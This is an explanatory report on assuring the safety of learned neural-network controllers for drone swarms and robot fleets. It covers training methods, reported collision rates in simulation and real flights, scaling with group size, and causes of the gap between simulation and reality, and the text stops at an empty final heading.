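# Safety assurance for learned controllers in drone swarms and robot fleets

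## What is a learned multi-robot controller, and what would make it safe?

A multi-robot controller is the software that decides how each machine in a group of drones or ground robots moves. Engineers used to write all of its rules by hand, but in a learned controller, some or all of the behaviour comes from training. An algorithm adjusts the numbers (weights) inside a neural network, usually in simulation, until the simulated group does its task well. The trained function, called the policy, takes in what one robot senses and returns that robot's next action. Research teams have flown such policies on small drones and hope to use them for tasks ranging from warehouse work to search and rescue.

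Assuring the safety of these systems is hard for two reasons. Nobody wrote the rule that a policy follows, so nobody can read and check it. The behaviour of a group also depends on how its members react to one another, which tests on a single robot do not reveal.

### One drone, one control cycle

The Crazyflie is a research quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that measures 9.2 cm and weighs 47 g. In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) flew six of them among obstacles, indoors and outdoors. Each drone carried its own copy of the same policy and did all its computation on board, using one processor core running at 168 MHz with 192 KB of memory.

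Each cycle starts with sensing. Four ranging sensors time the return of light from nearby surfaces, and each produces an 8 × 8 grid of distances 15 times a second. The software keeps only the middle row of each grid, 32 numbers in all, and treats anything beyond 2 m as 2 m away. Another sensor board measures the drone's speed over the ground and its height. An extended Kalman filter, a decades-old method for combining noisy measurements with a model of motion, uses those readings to estimate the drone's position and velocity. Every drone broadcasts its own position estimate by radio 50 times a second, and each receiver keeps the estimates from its two nearest neighbours. A drone's estimate of the gap to a neighbour is therefore the difference between two position estimates with separate errors, and the neighbour's estimate may be 20 milliseconds old even when no message is lost.

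A simple planner has already drawn a smooth path straight to the goal, ignoring obstacles and other drones. It gives the policy the point on that path where the drone should be now. The policy takes this point, the drone's own motion, the 32 distances and data on the two neighbours, and returns four numbers between 0 and 1, one for each rotor. These numbers set the thrust directly, without a conventional autopilot.

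At 2 m/s, the top speed in these flights, a drone covers 13 cm between two depth readings, which is more than its own width. Delays and estimation errors matter because a policy can respond sensibly to a wrong input and still hit something. *REFLEX* (2026), on drones that recover after a collision, lists several policies that run on flight controllers and depend on estimates of position and velocity, which a hard collision corrupts. *Automatic Design of Verifiable Robot Swarms* (Coppola, 2021) describes a radio-based method that let tiny drones work out one another's relative positions in tight spaces. The method fails when two drones fly parallel to each other, so their steering software has to avoid this ordinary manoeuvre.

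### The layers that training can replace

Chiu and colleagues' policy handles everything from collision avoidance down to rotor control. Other designs use learning at different layers. The top layer is task allocation, which decides which robot goes to which goal. In *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* (2026), a network distributes robots among interchangeable goals, and a conventional controller that optimises motion a short way ahead moves the robots. The next layer is route planning, the subject of *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026). Below that is collision avoidance. The policy that Rivière, Hönig and colleagues trained in *GLAS* (2020) outputs a velocity or an acceleration, and other software controls the rotors. The lowest layer is motor control. *CrazyMARL* (2025)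 describes a policy that issues motor commands 250 times a second while two drones carry a load on cables.

Even systems described as "end-to-end" usually estimate position with conventional methods. The *CrazyMARL* drones used a Kalman filter to estimate their own state and got their teammates' positions from motion-capture cameras in the room. The outdoor drones in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relied on a hand-designed laser-ranging algorithm; the learned part took about 4 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond cycle. Designers seeking certification also tend to keep basic flight control conventional. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictable flight core on each drone, with a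 separate hardware monitor between the core and a swarm coordinator that is treated as untrusted. The design has not yet been tested on hardware or in flight. Anyone claiming that a "learned swarm" is safe therefore has to specify which layer the claim covers.

### Central and decentralised control

A central controller collects every robot's readings, works out a joint plan and sends each robot its part. *Synthesizing Decentralized Controllers with Graph Neural Networks and Imitation Learning* (Gama, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains that engineers prefer this approach when communication delay is negligible, because established methods can then solve the problem. As the team grows, so does the traffic to and from the centre, and the resulting delays make the approach unworkable beyond small teams. The centre is also a single point of failure. TII's *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm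 Security, Resilience, and Safety* adds that drones fly out of the base station's range.

Under decentralised control, each robot chooses its actions based on what it senses and what its neighbours send. Information from a neighbour is one time step old, information from a neighbour's neighbour is two steps old, and so on. Two robots that both intend to cooperate can therefore choose conflicting actions, because they act on different information. Gama and colleagues point out that finding the best decentralised controller is intractable even for simple linear systems whose centralised version has a textbook solution. The main argument for learning is that a trained approximation may outperform a hand-designed one when nobody can derive the best controller.

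A decentralised group still depends on its network. In the field experiments in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), robots checked their own paths for future collisions. Unreliable links and broadcast delays, rather than computing power, limited the size of the swarm.

### Three ways to train

The first way is imitation, a form of supervised learning. Rivière and colleagues generated random maps and had a slow central planner solve them. For each robot at each moment in a solution, they recorded the planner's action and only the surroundings within the robot's sensing radius. They then trained a network to reproduce the action from this local view. The resulting controller runs on a cheap microcontroller, and in simulation it got stuck less often than conventional local methods. It cannot fully match the planner, however, because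 two situations can look identical to a robot but require different moves when the deciding fact, such as a blocked corridor, is out of range.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller without an expert to imitate. The designer writes a reward, a number that the simulator computes at every step, and the algorithm searches for weights that make the expected total as large as possible. Chiu and colleagues combined terms for following the path, sparing the motors and staying safe. The safety term subtracts points for crashing, for flying below 0.2 m and for coming too near an obstacle or another drone. Such a penalty discourages unsafe actions but doesn't forbid them. If a collision loses 100 points and squeezing through a gap gains 1, squeezing through raises the expected total whenever the chance of a collision is below 1 in 100. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but not to zero, and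 it also makes standing still score better by comparison. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) names this conflict between reward and penalty as a main obstacle to safe reinforcement learning in groups. Chiu and colleagues also penalised disagreement with a control barrier function, a formula that marks out safe states and limits actions accordingly, but they used it only during training, so nothing overrides the policy in flight.

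Centralised training with decentralised execution is the most common way to organise reinforcement learning for teams, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024). It uses two networks. The policy chooses robot *i*'s action from that robot's own observation, while the critic estimates how well things are going and may use the state of the whole group and every robot's actions. In *LEARN*, the critic received exact distances to the nearest obstacles, including those in the drone's blind spots. The critic improves the training signal, but the deployed system drops or ignores it, according to the textbook account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Safety evidence therefore has to cover the policy alone, with the more limited information it will have in use.

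Developers freely combine these methods. *Minimizing Worst-Case Weighted Latency for Multi-Robot Persistent Monitoring* (2026) describes a team policy trained first to imitate a hand-written heuristic and then by reinforcement learning with a central critic. This approach gave the best results of the learning methods tried.

### Why one policy can serve any number of robots

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs. If six numbers describe each robot (position and velocity in three dimensions), a network built for ten robots has 60 inputs and cannot take an eleventh. Its output can also change when two identical robots swap places in the input order, even though the physical situation is the same.

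Rivière and colleagues avoid both problems by summing. One small network, φ, processes each neighbour separately, and a second network, ρ, processes the sum of the results. The output is ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₘ)). The sum is a vector of the same length for two neighbours as for twelve, and the order of the terms doesn't change it.

A graph neural network extends the idea to robots that pass messages. Let X be a table with one row of measurements per robot, and let S be a square table whose entry for two different robots is zero unless they are in contact. Multiplying S by X gives each robot a weighted sum of its own measurements and those of its direct neighbours. Multiplying by S again adds measurements from the neighbours' neighbours, relayed one step at a time. The basic layer in Gama and colleagues' work adds up the terms SᵏXHₖ for k from 0 to K, where the tables Hₖ hold the trained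 weights. The size of each Hₖ depends only on the number of inputs and outputs per robot. With six inputs, three outputs and K = 2, there are three tables of 18 weights each, or 54 weights in total, whether there are ten robots or a thousand. Every robot uses the same 54 weights and can compute its own row of the result from local messages. *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks* (2019) concluded that the same trained weights can therefore run on any network of robots.

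A policy that can run at a new team size may still perform poorly there, because a swarm twice as dense produces sums that may never have occurred in training. Zhang and colleagues trained with 8 robots and tested with more than 1,000. In a similar test with up to 512 robots, *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that safety rates fell as the swarm grew larger and denser. *MAST* (2025), which studies a policy for spreading robots over an area, acknowledges that its training data limited the policy to evenly spread environments of constant density. Any safety claim therefore has to include the number of robots and the space between them among its stated conditions.

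### What can go wrong

Guidance from the University of York's *1.1 Identifying hazards* starts from the point that nobody can define safe behaviour before listing the hazards, and adds that nobody can prove such a list complete. For drone swarms and robot fleets the usual entries are these:

- **Collision**, with another robot, with an obstacle or with a person. People need rules of their own. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, wrote sample requirements for robots that fetch coats in a public cloakroom: below 0.5 m/s within 2 m of a trained worker, and below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a visitor.
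- **Leaving the permitted area.** A drone that loses control out of its pilot's sight can cross its boundary into airspace that other aircraft use. Giacomossi and colleagues set a strict limit on loss of control for this reason, even over thinly populated land.
- **Deadlock**, in which robots avoid collision but block one another and make no progress. Two robots that meet in a doorway and each wait for the other are the simplest case. In a cloakroom the blocked path may be one that people need.
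- **One fault that spreads through the fleet.** A drone that broadcasts a wrong position can send its neighbours into each other.

Shared software can also cause the last hazard. Giacomossi and colleagues give each drone two independent navigation channels, each of which may fail about once in 10,000 hours, and multiply the rates to estimate that both fail together about once in 100 million hours. This calculation holds only if the channels fail independently, which copies of one policy do not. A glare, a gust or an odd arrangement of obstacles that makes one copy fail will do the same to every copy that encounters it, and a fleet in the same weather may encounter it all at once, so adding more drones with the same policy does not protect against such failures.

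### Safety, liveness and the number of pairs

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, defined a safety property as a statement that something will not happen and a liveness property as a statement that something must happen. Zhang and colleagues apply both to robots. If r is the radius of a circle that encloses one robot, safety means that the centres of any two robots always stay more than 2r apart and that each robot's centre always stays more than r from every obstacle. Liveness means that each robot eventually reaches its goal.

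A fleet that never leaves its chargers is safe in this sense but useless. A deadlocked fleet fails in the same way, because its robots keep their separation distances but never reach their destinations. Safety and progress also need different evidence. A recording can show that two drones touched, but no finite recording can show that a robot would never have arrived. Engineers therefore set deadlines that can be tested. One of the cloakroom requirements is that every robot away from the delivery site must move at least once every 100 seconds, and a test can detect a breach of that.

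Safety usually takes precedence. For a search-and-rescue swarm, Giacomossi and colleagues allow fewer than one collision involving several drones per billion flight hours, and fewer than one failure to find the target per thousand.

Safety between robots is a condition on pairs, so testing pairs seems a natural way to establish it. A fleet of n robots has n(n−1)/2 pairs, which means 45 pairs for 10 robots, 4,950 for 100, and 499,500 for 1,000. If every pair had a 1 in 100,000 chance of colliding during a mission, 10 robots would have a collision about once in 2,200 missions, while 1,000 robots would average about five collisions per mission.

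Interactions among three or more robots are a bigger difficulty than the number of pairs. When all robots run the same policy, tests on one pair provide some information about every pair, but they don't show what happens when a third robot arrives. If a drone in a corridor has another drone closing in on each side, the rules for the two pairs require it to move in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues note that there may be no action within the motors' limits that satisfies all the pairwise conditions. A policy may also respond to two neighbours together in a way that its responses to each one alone would not predict, and the *LEARN* policy receives no data about a third neighbour.

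Testers also cannot try every arrangement. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and if each pair is either in or out of contact, there are up to 2⁴⁵ patterns, about 35 trillion. Geometry rules out many of them, but each remaining pattern can occur with many different speeds, distances and message delays. Lamport gave the same reason for proving programs correct. When several processes run at once, their events can happen in too many different orders to test.

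Success rates for individual robots can also make a group look more reliable than it is. In one of Chiu and colleagues' simulated tasks with 24 drones, 88% of the drones reached their goals without a collision, but all 24 did so in only 16% of the runs. If the drones had failed independently, that figure would have been about 5%. Instead, failures tended to occur in the same runs, as one would expect when a single collision can make two drones fail.

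### What assurance asks for

Assurance is the planned work that gives people good grounds for confidence in a system. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite an international standard that uses the phrase "adequate confidence that an entity will fulfil requirements for quality". They found that existing robot standards cover individual robots but not what arises from interactions within a swarm.

Confidence in a system applies only under stated conditions, which make up its operational design domain. They include the place, weather, speed, traffic and number of robots for which the system is meant. The cloakroom robots need a dry, smooth floor with no step higher than 0.5 cm, and visitors who carry devices that reveal their position. The *LEARN* drones trained among fixed obstacles that reach from floor to ceiling, so one row of each depth grid was enough. A table top or a hanging cable could fall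 outside that row, so a room with either is outside the domain. A safety case is a document that combines the conditions, requirements and evidence into one argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

For ordinary aircraft software, much of that argument is based on the code. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers link each requirement to the lines that implement it, and each line back to a requirement, to show that the code is complete and every line has a purpose. A rule such as "stop if anything is closer than half a metre" may take one line, which a reviewer can find, read and test.

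A trained policy has no such line. Even a small network of 5,000 weights, a size that runs on a Crazyflie, spreads any tendency to stop across many weights that also help keep the drone level. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that tracing can no longer show that the implementation is complete, and that developers cannot guarantee the absence of unintended behaviour. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) agrees about the weights but finds that the standard does not require such detailed tracing for Level D, a category of low-criticality software.

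*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a European aviation report that describes the link from requirements to a trained implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". Here, "statistical" applies to the evidence that the network's output meets the requirement. The network itself, once its weights are frozen, returns the same output every time it gets the same input, unless its designers have it pick actions at random. Training makes good behaviour likely in situations like those in the simulator. For any other situation, somebody has to test the policy, prove something about it, or build a safeguard that works when the policy is wrong.

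## How often do trained policies collide in simulation and on real robots?

Developers first test a policy in simulation, where collisions do no damage and one computer can fly hundreds of drones at once. The results depend heavily on the task. In tests with eight simulated drones among obstacles, about 3% of the drones collided or failed to arrive on the easier courses, and about 16% did when they had to swap places. Larger groups usually did much worse. Reports of real flights describe few or no collisions, but most omit the number of flights, so readers can't calculate a collision rate from them.

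Researchers measure success in two ways. The per-robot rate is the share of robots that reach their goals without touching anything. The per-group rate is the share of runs in which every robot does so. Under either measure, a failure can be a collision or a robot that never arrives.

### From GLAS to policies that drive the rotors

GLAS, the 2020 policy by Rivière and colleagues, was trained on about 200,000 solutions from a central planner. In each solution, 4, 8 or 16 robots crossed an 8 m × 8 m area with obstacles on 10% or 20% of its grid. The tests used 2 to 32 robots, with ten new maps for every combination of robot count and obstacle density.

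The first version of GLAS steered idealised robots that can change velocity instantly. With up to 16 robots, its success rate per robot was about 20% higher than that of ORCA, a widely used hand-designed method in which each robot picks a velocity that avoids its neighbours. A second version controlled acceleration, which is closer to how a drone moves. It beat a simple hand-written controller by 15–20% with up to 16 robots, but did worse than it with 32, twice the largest number in training. Rivière and colleagues suspect that jostling helped the simple controller by pushing robots out of dead ends.

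They then flew the second version on up to 12 Crazyflies with up to three obstacles, in three scenarios, including one where drones swapped places through a narrow corridor. Motion-capture cameras supplied the positions. The team concluded that the policy works well on robots, but did not report how many flights or collisions there were.

GLAS uses a conventional controller for the rotors. Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to set the rotor thrusts directly and flew it on Crazyflies in a few scenarios without obstacles. But when several of the same researchers retrained that design in a room full of columns, only about 10% of the simulated drones reached their goals without a collision.

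*Collision Avoidance and Navigation for a Quadrotor Swarm* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) made three changes to fix this. First, each drone received a 3 × 3 grid of distances to the nearest obstacle instead of a list of the nearest obstacles. Second, an attention layer, the part of the network that computes how much weight each input gets, balanced neighbouring drones against obstacles. Third, because collisions take up only one or two of the 1,500 steps in a training run, the simulator saved the situation from 1.5 seconds before each collision and later restarted training from there, so that the policy trained on these situations repeatedly. Removing this replay raised the share of drones that collided from 5% to 12%, and removing the attention layer as well raised it to 20%.

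The main comparison put eight drones in a room 10 m on each side, with columns 0.6 m wide on 20% of the central grid. The new policy had a collision rate of 3%, compared with 25% for GLAS and 1% for a hand-designed method based on barrier functions, which the next section covers. The new policy was faster than the hand-designed method, taking 5 ms instead of 21 ms to choose an action, and coped better with the narrowest gaps.

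Many of the collisions behind GLAS's 25% probably occurred because the simulated quadrotors lagged behind their commands. GLAS includes a hand-derived safety formula with a proof that robots using it never collide, but the proof assumes that each robot moves exactly as commanded. Huang and colleagues passed GLAS's velocity commands to simulated quadrotors, which have to tilt before they can change direction.

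A Crazyflie drone could not run the full network, so Huang and colleagues trained a smaller one with 1,820 weights. Over 20 simulated runs, 4% of the drones it controlled collided and 88% succeeded; the rest stopped short of their goals. Eight real drones then flew among five obstacles, using cameras to get the drones' positions and a stored list for the obstacles' positions. The paper's graph labelled "physical deployment" shows the small network's training in simulation, and the paper gives no collision rate for the real flights.

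### Flights with onboard sensors

LEARN, the six-drone system of Chiu and colleagues, used neither the cameras nor the list. Its simulated tests used eight drones on 50 random courses per task. In the first task, all the drones crossed an obstacle field in the same direction, and 97.5% of them arrived without a collision. In the second, the drones had to swap positions, so their paths crossed. Only 84% of them arrived without a collision, and all eight succeeded in only 48% of the runs.

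Chiu and colleagues compared LEARN with two conventional planners, Ego-Swarm 2 and HDSM, which need far more computing power and exchange whole planned paths by radio. When the drones swapped places, every drone succeeded in 44% of the Ego-Swarm 2 runs and 34% of the HDSM runs. LEARN's success rate was slightly higher than Ego-Swarm 2's, but about 10% of its drones hit another drone, compared with 4% for Ego-Swarm 2.

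Two published tables for LEARN give different collision rates for the same straight-line test with eight drones. One reports that 2% of drones hit another drone and 2% hit an obstacle, while the other reports 8% and 12%. The lower figures are more likely to be right, because both tables report that 97.5% of the drones arrived without a collision, which would be impossible if 12% had hit an obstacle.

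In the real flights, six drones followed a 10 m line through six obstacle layouts, in a warehouse and outdoors. Four drones exchanged places through gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 m, and three met head-on at a triangle of obstacles, where one stopped to let another through. The paper reports "near zero collision rates" but not the number of flights or collisions.

Choi, Ko and colleagues in South Korea removed the radio in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026). They built drones 25 cm across that find one another with a laser scanner and reflective tape. Only the leader has the destination, and it follows a conventional planner. The followers run a learned policy that keeps them close to their neighbours and away from obstacles, so they follow the leader without identifying it.

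Choi and colleagues trained a policy with one leader drone and four followers among randomly placed pillars, then ran 100 simulated trials in each test setting. A trial succeeded only if every drone followed the leader to the destination without a collision. The success rate was 97% among pillars at least 5 m apart and 72% in a detailed forest that had not been part of training. The best of three existing methods, all using the same simulated sensors, succeeded in 31% of the forest trials.

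Five real drones then flew at five sites, two indoors and three outdoors, including a patch of dense low vegetation. The paper reports one flight at each site, and no drone touched an obstacle or another drone in any of the five. Most earlier work doesn't give such a clear count of flights and collisions.

### What happens when the group grows

Choi and colleagues also tested their policy with both fewer and more drones than in training. The table shows the percentage of simulated trials in which the whole group succeeded.

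| Smallest gap between obstacles | 3 drones | 5 drones (as in training) | 7 drones | 9 drones | 11 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 93% |
| 10 m | 100% | 99% | 96% | 84% | 70% |
| 5 m | 93% | 97% | 88% | 56% | 46% |

Increasing the group size did little harm in open space, and 5 m gaps did little harm to a group of five, but combining a larger group with 5 m gaps cut the success rate by half. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the group's width. The laser scanner covers only a little way below the horizontal, so the drones learned to stay at similar heights, and a larger group spreads sideways. Eleven drones formed a group about 4.6 m wide, which barely fits through a 5 m gap. Some of these failures were collisions, but a trial also failed if the followers lost sight of the leader or a drone flew too high or too low.

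LEARN reports collisions separately. When drones swapped places, the share that hit another drone rose from 9% in groups of 8 to 28% in groups of 24. That share slightly more than tripled as the group size tripled, although Chiu and colleagues call the increase "sublinear". The average number of drones involved in such collisions rose from about 0.7 per run to nearly 7, a similar rate of growth to the number of possible pairs of drones, which rose from 28 to 276. In groups of 24, all the drones succeeded in only 6% of runs.

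Huang and colleagues' success rate barely fell between 8 and 32 drones in the same room, but this does not directly contradict the GLAS results. Their graphs show separate training runs at each group size, which are evidence that training still works with 32 drones, but not that a policy trained with 8 can safely control 32. Their room was also 10 m high, while the robots in the GLAS simulations moved on a flat plane and could not pass above one another.

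The best number of neighbours for a drone to watch also differs between experiments. Huang and colleagues got their most stable results when each drone watched two neighbours, even in a swarm of 32, and watching all 31 others made performance worse. In Choi and colleagues' group of 11, going from five neighbours to six raised the success rate among closely spaced obstacles from 26% to 46%. Developers evidently can't infer a suitable number for one design from another, so they have to test it again if they change the size of the fleet.

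### How large is the gap between simulation and flight?

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on real machines. Recent work on single drones measures it more directly than the swarm papers do. *ASTER* (2026), which describes a system for flying with a hanging load, reports that top speeds in flight were within 6% of those in simulation, but one loop of the course took 1.34 seconds instead of 0.98, or 37% longer. Over two loops the difference shrank to 9%. A controller can therefore match simulation closely on one measure and poorly on another, and timing is important when two drones have to pass through the same gap one after the other.

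Success also depends on the surroundings. The camera-based policy in *GaussFly* (2026) trained in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real room. It succeeded in 80% of its real flights in that room and 65% in a room it had never seen. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a drone completed 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights in three indoor arenas. It did best where the obstacles were mainly poles and worse among plants, screens and stacked blocks. Both crashes in the densest arena happened in cluttered pockets, where the policy had also failed in simulation before the real flights.

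Some teams look for the gap between simulation and reality before flight by moving a policy from one simulator to a more detailed one. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) did this for 100 trajectories. The root-mean-square difference in the drone's position between the two simulators was 37 cm, and in the worst case the drone went 9.7 cm inside an obstacle's boundary. The proposed fix is to make every obstacle slightly larger during training. A real drone flew 11 of 12 legs without a collision. On the other leg it intruded by up to 8 cm, close to the worst case in the second simulator.

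Choi and colleagues provide a rough comparison for groups. Five drones stayed within an average radius of 1.4 to 1.6 m in simulation and 2.3 to 2.9 m in real flight. The courses were different, so the move from simulation to real drones may not explain the whole increase. Still, the five real drones took up at least as much room as 11 simulated ones, which failed in more than half of their trials with 5 m gaps.

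### Where the gap comes from

*Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists noise in depth images, drift in motion estimates, irregular delays and errors in rotor control as problems for a drone flying alone. Flying in a group makes some of these problems worse and adds others.

Choi and colleagues timed their software on the drone's own computer, then delayed the simulator's data on a drone's own motion and on obstacles by 0.1 seconds, and its data on neighbouring drones by 0.2 seconds. Data on neighbours take longer because the software must first pick them out of the laser data and track them. With a 0.2-second delay, two drones closing at 2 m/s are 40 cm nearer to each other than their data indicate.

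**Drifting position estimates.** A drone that works out its position by adding up small movements also adds up small errors. Flying alone, it may miss its goal by a few centimetres. When drones share positions by radio, two that have each drifted by 10 cm may be wrong about the distance between them by 20 cm. Rivière and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used motion-capture cameras, which removed this problem from their flights, so their results provide no evidence about drift. Choi and colleagues avoided part of the problem by measuring neighbours directly, and they withheld the drone's own map position from the policy. This approach requires each drone to see its neighbours, but trees can hide them, and beyond about 10 m the laser returned too few points to detect a drone of that size reliably.

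**Lost messages** affect only groups that communicate. Chiu and colleagues cut the broadcast rate in simulation from 50 to 5 messages a second and found no increase in collisions between drones. When drones swapped places, the collision rate was 8.9% at 50 messages a second and 6.1% at 5. They note that the drones averaged under 1 m/s. Two drones approaching each other at 0.5 m/s each get 20 cm closer between messages sent five times a second, but at the 2 m/s that LEARN reached in real flight, they would get 80 cm closer. Radios also fail in bursts, and the test did not include drones that go silent for a whole second, which is a harder case than slow but regular messages.

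A worn motor, a damaged propeller or a draining battery gives less thrust for the same command. A policy that sets thrust directly has no conventional autopilot beneath it to make up the shortfall. Training in an ideal simulator can add to the wear, because it can reward abrupt movements that strain real rotors. The reward used to train the vision-guided drone was designed to discourage such movements.

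Two drones of the same design differ slightly in weight, balance and motor strength. Chiu and colleagues had no accurate model of each drone, and measuring every drone in a large fleet is laborious. The drones in a group all run the same policy despite these differences, and a single weak drone is enough to cause a collision.

**Downwash** is the column of air that a drone pushes down to stay up. A drone that passes underneath sinks, sometimes abruptly. *Neural-Swarm* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on 34 g Crazyflies. One hovering 30 cm above another pushed the lower drone down with a force equal to the weight of 9 g. The standard motors can lift about 48 g on a full battery, so a single neighbour overhead uses almost two-thirds of the 14 g to spare. Planners usually avoid the problem by keeping these small drones 60 cm apart vertically. A simulator that treats drones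 as solid objects in still air has no downwash, and a policy trained in it may learn that flying just below a neighbour is safe.

### Varying the simulator during training

The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which means changing the simulator's physics and sensors at random while the policy trains. The procedure is simple:

1. The designer lists the quantities that may differ in reality, such as mass, thrust, drag and delay, and chooses a range for each.
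2. The simulator draws new values from those ranges, typically at the start of each practice flight, and adds fresh sensor noise at each step.
3. The policy is not told the values. To earn a high average reward, it has to find behaviour that works across the whole range.
4. The team freezes the weights and loads them onto the real drone. If there is no further training, researchers call this zero-shot transfer.

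Training simulations often vary physical conditions only modestly. The team that built the vision-guided drone varied its mass and resistance to rotation by 10% in either direction and added 5% noise to every movement, partly to imitate wind. They also blurred the simulated depth images, because blur most closely matched the errors they had seen outdoors. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Crazyflie drone learned to dodge moving obstacles while the simulator varied its velocity, thrust, drag and two kinds of delay. Choi and colleagues based their simulated noise on measurements of their own hardware, with a typical error of 2 cm in a neighbour's position and 5 cm/s in its velocity.

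It is hard to tell how much randomisation contributes, despite its popularity. A fair test would fly two policies on the same drones, one trained with randomisation and one without. Chiu and colleagues compared several variants of LEARN, and Choi and colleagues removed parts of their reward one at a time, but neither comparison included a policy trained without randomisation. Their flights show that policies trained with randomisation can work on real drones, but not how many collisions it prevented.

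There is evidence that too much randomization in training can hurt a policy's performance. LEARN's simulator randomly disturbs drones' motion after a collision so that the policy learns to recover. When Chiu and colleagues widened the range of these disturbances, the share of straight-line runs in which all eight drones succeeded fell from 88% to 2%. Only 0.5% of the drones hit another drone, fewer than before, but in almost every run at least one failed to finish properly. A policy trained for too wide a range of conditions may become too cautious or too clumsy to be useful in the conditions it actually meets.

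Randomisation also covers only what the designer thought to vary. For example, changing a drone's mass by 10% in training does not prepare the policy for downwash, which comes and goes as neighbours pass overhead.

### Learning the missing forces from flight data

Neural-Swarm deals with downwash by measuring it. The drones keep a conventional controller, and a neural network predicts only the force that the controller's equations leave out. Shi and colleagues began by mounting each drone on a scale to learn how much thrust its motors gave at different speeds and battery levels. They then flew two drones close together and recorded their motion. At each moment, the missing force follows from Newton's second law:

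missing force = mass × measured acceleration − gravity − rotor thrust

The network learned to predict the vertical part of this force from the relative positions and velocities of nearby drones, using the same summing design as GLAS. In flight, the controller adds thrust to cancel the predicted push. With better control, the drones could then fly closer together, and the team repeated the process with three drones and with four. Each scenario needed about one minute of flight data.

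The test was deliberately difficult. The drones swapped sides at different heights and at one point were all stacked 20 to 25 cm apart. Each controller flew the test six times. The table gives the largest height error of any drone, in centimetres.

| Controller | 2 drones | 3 drones | 4 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned force | 9.4 | 13.9 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
| Network trained on 2 drones | 2.7 | 15.0 | 29.4 | no result |
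| Network trained on 3 drones | 2.6 | 8.2 | 14.0 | 15.9 |
| Network trained on 4 drones | 2.4 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 15.0 |

A network trained on four drones cut the worst error by about three-quarters for two drones and by half for five. Without the network, a drone in the group of five strayed by more than the distance between neighbours. Even the best network left an error of 15 cm in that group, more than half the spacing, partly because the motors sometimes reached their limit, although Shi and colleagues had already replaced the standard motors with stronger ones.

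The second row is the most important for safety. A network trained only on data from two drones reduced the error for two, but for three and four the error was larger than with no network. The push from two drones overhead is not the sum of the pushes from each, so the network could not learn about groups from data on pairs. Training on three drones was enough to give useful predictions for five in this task, but the experiment doesn't show how far that extends.

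Shi and colleagues also proved a limit on the tracking error. The limit depends on how fast the network's prediction error can change, and the proof assumes a bound on this rate. To calculate the limit for a new formation, engineers have to measure that bound using flight data.

### Continuing to train on the real drones

The third remedy is fine-tuning, in which a policy trained in simulation is trained further on experience from the real machines. It can correct for effects that nobody thought to simulate. However, LEARN, *ASTER*, *GaussFly* and Huang and colleagues' policy all flew without it, so their flights don't show how much it would help.

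One obstacle to training on real drones is the flight time required. Choi and colleagues trained their policy for 500 million simulated steps, which at 100 steps a second would take a single drone 58 days of continuous flight. Fine-tuning takes far less time, but reinforcement learning still involves trying actions that may turn out badly. On real drones, some of those actions cause crashes, and in a group a single bad action can bring down two drones.

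*Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team* (2026) proposes a way to account for the crashes and flight time that training on real drones would involve. Its experiments do most of the training in a simple simulator and use a detailed one as a stand-in for reality. For any training in the detailed simulator, the evaluation counts crashes and the total airtime a physical fleet would need, so ten minutes of practice with six drones counts as an hour. Researchers can then compare training methods by the damage they would do as well as by the skill they produce. However, the comparison is still between two simulators, and the detailed one also differs from reality.

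### Do more flexible controllers lose more in transfer?

Work on small wheeled robots suggests that a designer should sometimes limit what training can change. In the AutoMoDe experiments of 2014, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues compared two automatic ways to design controllers for 20 e-pucks, robots about 7 cm across, on two tasks: gathering in one place and collecting items. One method evolved the weights of a neural network, keeping and altering the versions that scored best in simulation. The other could only combine ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards light, with rules for switching between them. The evolved networks did better in simulation, but the restricted controllers did better on the real robots.

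The reversal may occur because a flexible controller can exploit details that are true only of the simulator. Ligot and Birattari later reproduced it without robots by designing controllers in one simulated model and testing them in another. Reality therefore doesn't have to be more complicated than the simulator for the reversal to occur, and any change in conditions may be enough.

The drone results point partly the other way. When Choi and colleagues moved from pillars to the detailed forest, their learned policy fell from 97% to 72%, while PACNav, a hand-designed method with far less freedom, fell from 82% to 31%. A rigid rule can also depend on its original surroundings, and training across varied conditions may make a flexible policy less dependent on any one of them. However, this comparison was in simulation, and the policy's five real flights did not include a hand-designed controller.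 Neural-Swarm offers evidence for using a learned network with restricted flexibility. Its designers limited how sharply the network's output could change when its input changed. A network trained on three drones still worked for five, but one trained on two failed despite the same limit.

### What a few dozen safe flights establish

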